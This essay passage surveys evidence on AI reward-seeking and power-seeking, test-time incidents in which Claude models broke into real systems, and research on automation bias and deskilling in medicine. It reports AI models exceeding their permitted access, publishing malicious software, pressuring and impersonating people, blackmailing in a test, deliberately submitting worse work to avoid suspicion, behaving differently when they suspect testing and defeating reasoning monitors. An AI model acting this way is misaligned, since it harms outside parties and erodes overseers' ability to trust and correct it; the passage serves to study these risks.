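Staged tests show behaviour at one moment. Two recent lines of research ask which tendencies reinforcement learning strengthens.

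*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to aim for a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the task behaves exactly like one that cares about the score. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If the copies behave differently, and each does what its own documents say the grader rewards, the researchers call the model a reward-seeker. They used training instead of stating the grader's preference in the instructions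 because a capable model might disbelieve the instructions or recognise a test.

They applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The trend was similar on average across 14 coding tests, some about choices as trivial as which kind of quotation marks to use.

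The implications for the versions people use, which do receive safety training, are less clear. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training fully solves the problem, because a model that seeks reward will score well if it correctly guesses what the graders want.

Højmark and colleagues don't claim to have found power-seeking. A model that tries to please its grader leaves the grader's power over it intact. The researchers distinguish models that treat reward as an end in itself from models that seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their method can't tell these apart, because both kinds follow the grader while it is watching. The difference would appear when the grader lost that power, because a model with a further purpose would then have no reason to keep pleasing it.

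Reward-seeking could still lead to power-seeking by the route described for the coffee robot. Controlling the grader is useful to a model if it can score higher that way than by doing the work. There is also some evidence that cheating spreads into other behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model in real coding environments. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. Højmark and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards what it believed graders wanted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

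Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants helps a model score well on many kinds of training task, while knowing how to sort a list helps with only a few.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the related question of how a trait can spread when nobody rewards it. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

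change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

The covariance measures how much the trait and the reward vary together. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and sounds confident in five of them. Four of the confident attempts and one of the others earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Half the attempts are confident, half earn the reward, and four in ten do both, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.3. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share of confident attempts rises by that amount, from 50% to 80%, even though the reward was for correct answers. Real training changes a model in much smaller steps.

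*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirmed the pattern in a toy system that chose from a fixed list of actions and was rewarded only for the quality of the action it chose. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany poor ones. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions had it.

Training will not teach models to seek power if they never try it during training, or if trying it never earns more reward. A ten-minute programming exercise offers few opportunities to try. But developers now want agents for projects that last days and involve money, accounts and other people's permission, and agents that hold on to access may do better at these. Training could then reinforce power-seeking even if it rewarded only finished work.

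### Break-ins during tests

The incidents of 2026 are evidence from outside staged scenarios, though most began as tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of models reaching real systems. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four of its own cases. In each, a Claude model was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information as part of a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

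Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to open an account, so it looked for money to pay for the number. Like Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, it sought money as a means to another goal. It stopped looking when it found a free alternative.

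Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide evidence or cooperated with other agents. It faults them for recklessly carrying on when this could cause harm, and for interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

Mythos 5's conduct fits much better with using access as a means to complete the task than with wanting it for its own sake. A model that wanted access for its own sake would presumably have tried to keep it, or used it for something other than the exercise. But confusion is a serious rival explanation, because the instructions said that everything was simulated and the model repeatedly wrote that it believed this. Anthropic tested the confusion explanation in several ways.

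Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the history. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, and strengthened the evidence that the target was real. In about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model then wrote that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. So confusion can't fully explain its behavior. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, and this statement worked every time. In 22% of those runs, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same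 thing.

In a further experiment, Mythos 5 behaved more like someone who finds it hard to stop a job once they have started than like an agent coolly choosing means to an end. The researchers inserted a reminder to leave alone every system that the task did not name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The coffee robot weighs costs and benefits afresh at each moment, so a reminder shouldn't lose its effect within three steps.

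In another incident, an internal research model attacked outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, although it usually carried on when researchers replayed the situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It was much less likely to proceed when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task. These models differed in what they believed, but each was trying to complete the exercise or get out of it.

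The absence of concealment is weaker evidence about a model's goals than it is usually taken to be. A model that says everything is simulated has no obvious reason to hide its actions, whatever it wants. Mythos 5 was also somewhat more willing to admit possible harm in a note that it thought its operators would not read, 27% of the time against 13%. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which an earlier Claude Mythos model obtained answers it was not allowed to see, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. Hiding can help an agent finish a task, so an open agent and a secretive one may have the same goal and differ only in whether secrecy helped.

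LeCun's point about leaky test environments applies to these four cases, since better isolation would have prevented all of them. It applies less well to an incident the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. In both cases the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

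Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes later, less dramatic cases in which models ran commands on an outside server, submitted forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data. It rates the real-world impact as minimal. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

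Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most cases involved persistence, in which the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Mythos 5, for example, reached public records without paying the fee for them. This looks like over-eager pursuit of an ordinary office task, and the extra access was of no use for anything else. Some of the forms the models submitted were mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to stop before the final step but submitted a form because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic thinks it was producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police had marked the tip as spam and were more concerned that two months passed before anyone told them.

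Agents have also put pressure on people outside these laboratories. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that offered a change to a widely used programming library. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. In October, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, agents attacked a research organisation's website and impersonated its staff after testers had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. The testing firm, Trajectory Labs, said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The instruction never to give up ruled out stopping, which was the only acceptable response to an impossible task.

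It is hard to say how often such incidents happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to cause a serious incident. In a simulation modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, where the only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The improvement supports LeCun's view that developers can correct such faults, but 30% is still unacceptably high.

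### Good behaviour under observation

Some of the best evidence against a general drive for power comes from Google. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gave three Gemini models ordinary programming work on Google's real safety code, some of which monitors models like them. A model that wanted to escape supervision could have weakened that code while appearing to do its job. No model did so unless researchers had added instructions that gave it a hidden goal or urged it to think about its own situation.

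A model with intrinsic ambition should have shown it here, because the opportunity was real enough and no story cast it as a villain. The result is good evidence that those models don't seize every chance to gain power. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, or about a model that waits for a better chance. Small samples are weak evidence even about ordinary behaviour. A model that sabotaged one run in seven would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without sabotage, and Lynch and colleagues used 20 runs for each model.

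Google could once also argue that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposed testing whether a model can work out its circumstances and get round oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, even if it is inclined to. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, has weakened that argument. In its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google can't rule out that the model is approaching the level at which it could undermine human oversight unless Google takes further precautions. Reassurance must now come from what such models are inclined to do, which is harder to test.

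A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. This suspicion was more common in the scenarios most relevant here, those about shutdown and tasks that gave it a lot of freedom. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs in which it said the situation was real, but in about 7% of runs in which it said it was a test. According to thezvi, Argon suspects tests much more often than its predecessors. In one example, it decided against sabotage, reasoning that it would end up in a research paper as a famous deceptive AI.

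A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Gemini sometimes concluded that a scenario was testing its skill at deception and tried to pass. Højmark and colleagues saw models choose the users' preference over the grader's because the models thought graders would reward this, which makes a reward-seeking model look loyal to users. Because suspicion can shift results in either direction, a test result can't simply be adjusted up or down to allow for it.

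Realistic tests are harder for models to recognise, and Google's models rarely remarked that the programming work might be a test, though a model may notice without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and examined whether they could tell such tests from real use. A commenter on the Google work pointed out that the British team had found much more awareness by showing a model one transcript of each kind and asking which was the test. One of the Google researchers expected Gemini to score higher on that measure too, but considered it an upper limit, because a test is easier to spot when the model knows that one of the two transcripts must be one.

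Researchers also try to learn a model's motives from the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this can mislead them. Mythos 5 insisted that its surroundings were simulated, which also persuaded an automated monitor. Anthropic admits it relied too much on the model's own account when it first described the incidents as operational failures. According to thezvi, when Argon has a motive to defeat monitors that read its reasoning, it often can, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The safety report thezvi quotes says Google avoids training its models directly against such monitors because it wants the reasoning to stay useful for spotting misalignment.

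## What it means to hand judgement to a machine

Anthropic's researchers were able to check Mythos 5's account of its break-ins, and in the end they did. Claim C, that deskilling and dependence are the more realistic route to harm, is about people who don't check, or who no longer can. Writers on the subject often use "reliance" for several different conditions, some of them harmless:

- Using a tool: a person does the task, and the machine helps with part of it.
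- Delegating: the machine does the task, but the person can still tell whether it did it well.
- Automation bias: the person could assess the machine's advice but accepts it over their own knowledge or other evidence.
- Deskilling: the person loses an ability because the machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Someone who starts out with the machine may never acquire the ability at all.
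- Dependence: the person can't stop using the machine without serious loss.

People hand their judgement to a machine when they let its output settle a question that they are unwilling or unable to assess themselves. Automation bias makes them unwilling, and deskilling makes them unable. Dependence is a separate problem, because a person may understand a machine perfectly and still be unable to do without it.

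A shopkeeper who multiplies 48 by 21 on a calculator expects about 1,000, so she notices if she hits an extra zero and gets 10,080. If she has forgotten long division, she has lost a skill, but she can still catch the slip with a rough estimate, and a new calculator is cheap. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, would call this loss "unlearning" if she chose to give up the skill and no longer got any value from it.

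A driver who follows a satnav past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias. Another driver might read maps very well and still depend on the satnav, because her employer's delivery schedule leaves no time to stop and check a map. Whole industries can depend on satellite navigation too. According to a NASA warning about solar storms, quoted in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024), GPS also controls the clocks behind financial transactions. This is dependence without deskilling, because few people could ever time bank transfers by hand.

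A doctor who reads a scan before looking at the software's opinion can weigh her own reading against it. If she sees a faint shadow but lets it go because the software marks the scan as clear, she shows automation bias, because she had the evidence and set it aside. After ten years of leaving scans to the software, she may not see the shadow at all. A Polish study that Belshaw cites measured this kind of loss in doctors who examine the bowel. Her trainee, who has never read a scan unaided, never developed the skill in the first place. Belshaw reports that medical educators call this "never-skilling", and that they use "mis-skilling" for learning the machine's errors. The hospital becomes dependent once it has let so many specialists go that scans would pile up whenever the software failed.

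The judge is in the most difficult position. Suppose a risk score gives a defendant a 70% chance of reoffending. If she jails him, nobody will find out whether he would have reoffended, so she can't learn from the cases in which the score was too high. She also has to decide whether a 70% chance justifies prison, which no prediction can settle. If she jails everyone the software marks as high risk, she has handed over both the prediction and the decision about how much risk justifies prison, perhaps without noticing the second.

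### Kind, competence and worth

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, thought that computers should not make the judge's decision at all. It troubled him that ELIZA's users believed it was intelligent. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right. But he objected that they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* traces this objection to his distinction between deciding, which is calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement and draws on non-mathematical things like emotion.

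Weizenbaum's position has a weaker and a stronger version. In the passage Berry quotes, he argues that computers shouldn't be given tasks that demand wisdom because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". Building a wise computer would answer this objection. But he also says that only humans should attempt some acts of thought, "however intelligent machines may be made to be", in a passage about a system that would interview psychiatric patients, which appears in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). Greater intelligence would not answer this stronger objection, and it may not bring wisdom either. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

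Human judges also decide on bases that nobody should accept, such as prejudice or a wish to get home early, and an innocent defendant would probably prefer the right verdict from a machine to the wrong one from a person. Weizenbaum's argument is strongest where whoever makes the decision owes something to the person it affects. A judge who sends a man to prison owes him reasons he can dispute and has to answer for the sentence, whereas a score, even a correct one, provides neither reasons nor someone to answer for it.

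Dennett's worry about "clueless machines" is different, because he had no objection in principle to letting machines decide. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes people giving up control in steps that each make sense. It would be foolish to do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster, or to memorise train timetables that are on your phone. He thinks doctors will be morally obliged to use a diagnostic system's results if it outperforms human experts. He sees nothing wrong with this as long as people don't overestimate what the machines understand and somehow keep their own skills from wasting away.

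These two conditions can conflict with the obligation. A doctor who must follow the machine whenever it is better will get little practice at diagnosis once it is nearly always better. Dennett doesn't explain how to resolve this, writing only "somehow". He is more specific about how to keep people from overestimating machines. In a later book, which Maden quotes, he warns against "prematurely ceding authority" to machines and proposes that advertisers should have to admit their software's shortcomings. He also proposes mocking systems that adopt human voices and jailing people who build machines to impersonate humans.

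In *AI Is an Existential Threat* (Scientific American, 2023), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits is concerned with what people lose even if the machine does its job well. He describes humans as "judgment-making creatures" who weigh up every day whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. He expects people to get worse at making these judgements as they make fewer of them. He also says that recommendation software reduces the pleasure of coming across something by chance. He thinks humanity would survive these losses but live a poorer life.

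Eisikovits dismissed fears of catastrophe partly because AI was far from being able to plan the steps towards a goal, but agents now do this routinely. His argument about judgement doesn't depend on that claim, but he still needs to show which judgements are worth keeping. Someone who no longer chooses what to watch may not lose much, and a loan officer with less routine work may think harder about the difficult cases.

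A perfect risk score would show most clearly how the three disagree. Dennett would have no complaint about the machine's competence, though he would still worry about what happens if it breaks down. Weizenbaum would object because he thinks this kind of decision belongs to people. Eisikovits would also object, but his reason has little to do with machines. If a man let a wise friend make all his decisions, Weizenbaum's argument would not apply, since a human would be judging, but the man would still have lost most of what Eisikovits values.

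### Ceding too early, and ceding to something better

Dennett's word "prematurely" implies that people could also hand over authority at the right time. Handing it over too early means trusting a machine that is less able than people believe. If the machine really is better, the problem is different, because its answers give people no reason to take the work back.

The research group Epoch AI has shown that the first case still exists. It gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

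*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. One mistake would have been especially easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Readers who knew how to run such an experiment might have suspected the set-up, but others would have learned something false.

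The second case comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, the proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Claude has since cut it to 76,000. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need more than 600 days to read the first version and less than three to read the shorter one, though reading that fast would hardly be enough to understand it.

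Mathematicians can accept such a proof without trusting Claude, because the checking program doesn't depend on how Claude found it. They still have to trust the program and make sure that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis. But most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can confirm that a researcher has picked out the right finding or that a sentence is fair. Another AI model could review the work, but somebody would still have to judge that review.

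Systems from the same few companies can therefore be better than people at one task and worse than an ordinary employee at another. Their weaknesses are also becoming harder to describe. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* notes that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities are no longer simple errors or invented facts. People used to see obvious mistakes and remember to check. When a machine rarely makes such mistakes, people can trust it too much in the areas where it is still weak.

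As AI improves, there will be fewer tasks that people hand over too early, so Dennett's warning will apply less often and the worry about losing control will apply more often. A doctor has little reason to overrule a machine that is nearly always right, and after a while she may not know when she should. In *AI #197*, thezvi considers this problem for a superintelligence that shares our values. Many people now say that they oppose handing the future over to AI, but thezvi points out that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" and expects strong pressure to hand it over anyway.

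### When a better machine gives worse results

A machine can improve while the final results get worse, if the person checking it becomes worse at catching errors. Suppose software reads scans and makes 2 errors in every 100 cases. A practised reviewer catches 70% of them, so 0.6 errors per 100 get through. The software then improves and makes only 1 error per 100, but the reviewer now sees fewer mistakes and does less of the reading herself, so she catches only 20%. As a result, 0.8 errors per 100 get through, a third more than before.

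If the machine makes *m* errors per 100 cases and the reviewer catches a share *r* of them, *m* × (1 − *r*) errors get through. The table gives the result for other illustrative values.

| Machine's errors per 100 | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

With the improved machine, patients are better off as long as the reviewer still catches more than 40% of its errors. Her catch rate could fall to 40% without any loss of skill. At the start she caught 1.4 errors per 100 and missed 0.6. If the improvement removed only obvious errors that she used to catch, 0.4 of those would remain along with the 0.6 she missed, so she would catch 40% of the total. Only the further fall to 20% has to come from lost skill or attention.

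Once the machine makes fewer than 0.6 errors per 100, the outcome is better than it was at the start even if nobody reviews its work. Delegation can be right well before that point. If a practised doctor working alone makes 3 errors per 100, a rate of 0.8 is much better, and a hospital that went back to unaided doctors to protect their skills would harm its patients.

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling the machine when it is right. Suppose the machine makes 1 error per 100 answers, and she catches 20% of its errors but wrongly overrules one correct answer in 200. Then 0.8 of the machine's errors get through and she adds about 0.5, for a total of about 1.3 errors per 100 answers, compared with 1 without her.

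The possibility of breakdowns is a reason to keep people in practice. Suppose a practised doctor working without the machine makes 3 errors per 100 cases, and one who has lost the habit makes 10. In the original arrangement, the machine makes 2 errors per 100 cases and the practised doctor catches 70% of them. A much better machine makes 0.5, but the doctor who has lost the habit catches only 20% of them. If the machine is unavailable in one case out of 100, the better machine still results in fewer errors overall, about 0.5 per 100 against 0.62. If it is unavailable in five, it results in more, 0.88 against 0.72. Whether the lost skill matters therefore depends on how often people have to manage without the machine, and on whether it fails in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

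### In defence of delegating

People have always relied on judgements they can't assess. Hardly anyone who crosses a bridge could check the engineer's calculations, and few patients know whether the pharmacist has given them the right dose. Maden remarks that politicians, scientists and emergency services each know some things and nobody knows everything. This division of labour frees people to become good at something, and delegating to machines looks like another case of it.

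Earlier warnings about lost skills also make the current ones look exaggerated. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. The king had a point, since few people today can recite an epic poem, but writing gave us far more than it took away. Calculators caused similar worries in schools. As Belshaw says, some skills are not worth keeping. Defenders of delegation can also argue that keeping doctors in practice would mean giving some patients worse diagnoses.

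This is a strong defence, and it refutes the view that losing a skill is bad in itself. But a reader still decides what to do after consulting a book, and anybody with a pencil can check a calculator. The comparison with the pharmacist fails because, although I may be unable to check her work, another pharmacist can. If machines take over pharmacy and nobody trains for it, there may be no one left who can check the machines' work. Some people, though not everyone, need the skills to oversee the machine, and Belshaw points out that judging whether an AI has done a job well usually takes skill in that job.

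### The operator's impossible task

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why those skills are hard to keep. She studied control rooms in process industries such as chemical plants, and took some examples from aircraft. The designers tended to regard the human operator as unreliable and to automate as much as they could. The operator was left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also had to watch the automatic system and take over if it went wrong.

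Even a highly motivated person can't watch a machine effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it isn't working.

Taking over from the machine is harder still. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. An expert who has only watched for a long time becomes inexperienced again. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment, which manual operators used to get by arriving up to half an hour before their shift. He will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so he needs to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge mentions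 one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless the managers were there.

Her deepest point is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the job, the operator can't know which of the computer's decisions to accept. She calls this "an impossible task". In her day, the people watching the machines had once done the work by hand and still relied on those skills. She warned that later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have them, a problem now called never-skilling.

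ufried, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her paper to office workers who supervise AI agents. Most of them have an advantage over her operators, because a contract doesn't boil over while somebody reads it. But an agent can produce contracts faster than anyone can read them, and extra time doesn't tell a reviewer which answer to accept if she couldn't have written either. Sometimes she can judge by results, as when a program runs or a patient recovers. The judge with the risk score can't do even that for the people she jails.

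Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. If people couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. She recommended that machines fail obviously, and that a computer whose decisions people must check in detail use methods they can follow, even if these are less efficient. She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

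The hospital could follow this advice by having the reviewer read one scan in 20 without the software. Suppose this keeps her catch rate at 60%, and she makes 3 errors per 100 scans when she works alone. With a machine that makes 1 error per 100, about 0.53 errors per 100 scans get through, compared with 0.8 if she never practises, so the practice benefits patients as well as her. With a machine that makes only 0.1 errors per 100, practising on real patients raises the total from 0.08 to about 0.19. The hospital would then accept more mistakes in ordinary cases so that somebody could still step in when the machine failed. Practising on a simulator would not put patients at risk, but as Bainbridge observed, no one can simulate a fault they don't know about.

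## Evidence that people over-rely on machines and lose skills

The reviewer whose catch rate fell from 70% to 20% was an invented example, but Dratsch and colleagues put real radiologists in a similar position. They asked 27 of them to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was fake. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

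The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. So when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group scored more than half of the mammograms incorrectly, either by following the machine or by making an error of their own.

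These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with none. The error rate was also artificially high, since a hospital would soon get rid of software that was wrong in 30% of cases. If the software were wrong in only 5%, and the radiologists reacted to each suggestion as they did in the experiment, the very experienced ones would score 80.5% of all mammograms correctly, compared with 71.3% at the experiment's error rate. The inexperienced ones would score 76.7% instead of 61.7%. In practice, people would probably trust the better software more and so catch fewer of its mistakes.

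A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries. On some scans, the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were so small that two or three careful individuals might explain why the very experienced readers' result didn't change.

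Experience protected readers in both experiments, though only partly in the first. Bainbridge's warning that later generations would lack such experience applies to radiologists too.

A chatbot's advice may be harder to resist than a mark on a scan, because it comes in fluent, confident sentences. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly. However, at least one alarming report shows what can happen when people act on a chatbot's mistake.

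### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces made plans to intercept it. In September, citing four anonymous sources, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the warning came from a chatbot's error.

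An analyst studying intelligence about the ship's manifest asked a chatbot to interpret it. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, the chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by rechecking the manifest or asking someone who knew what such components look like.

The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports. Rereading the draft against the evidence would have been a second check. The new format probably made a third check less likely, because the report looked like any other to the people who received it. They could still have asked what the identification of the cargo was based on. The officers who planned the interception could also have asked before sending anyone to carry it out.

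Officials examined the underlying information only shortly before the planned boarding. By then, service members were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The officials saw that the identification was wrong and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

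Nobody has said publicly what the ship was carrying, which chatbot the analyst used or whether anyone had tried to verify the report earlier. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Analysts misread manifests long before chatbots existed, and without these details we cannot tell whether this analyst showed automation bias, lacked the knowledge to judge the answer or was in a hurry.

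We also can't tell from this case how common such errors are. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people in the US defence department used its AI platform within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. One near miss among so many prompts could mean that checks nearly always work, or that journalists never hear about most failures.

Still, a human check stopped the operation because the original information was available and the officials could assess it. If they had only asked another chatbot to confirm the report, they might have got the same answer.

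### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling among professionals is the Polish study that Belshaw cites, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covers doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, mainly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

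Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after it was introduced. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Allowing for chance, the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI.

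Another possible explanation is that the doctors were busier. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme during the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors would probably find fewer adenomas with or without the software. This fits the study's finding that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was lower than their earlier rate without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, however, this gap was small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues took account of patients' age and sex but acknowledge that the extra work may have affected the result.

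They also point out that detection rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, as one would expect if those high rates were due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no significant lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The software clearly helped the inexperienced group while it was on, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after its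 removal than at the start. Six doctors had lower rates at the end, five had higher rates and two were unchanged.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors could probably still recognise an adenoma, but may have got used to looking less carefully, as people do when they expect something else to catch what they miss. This would be a problem for a hospital whose software fails without warning, but it would be much easier to correct than a forgotten skill.

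The Norwegian trial could easily have missed a modest loss of skill, though, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked it. Any who ignored it for that reason were unlikely to become dependent on it.

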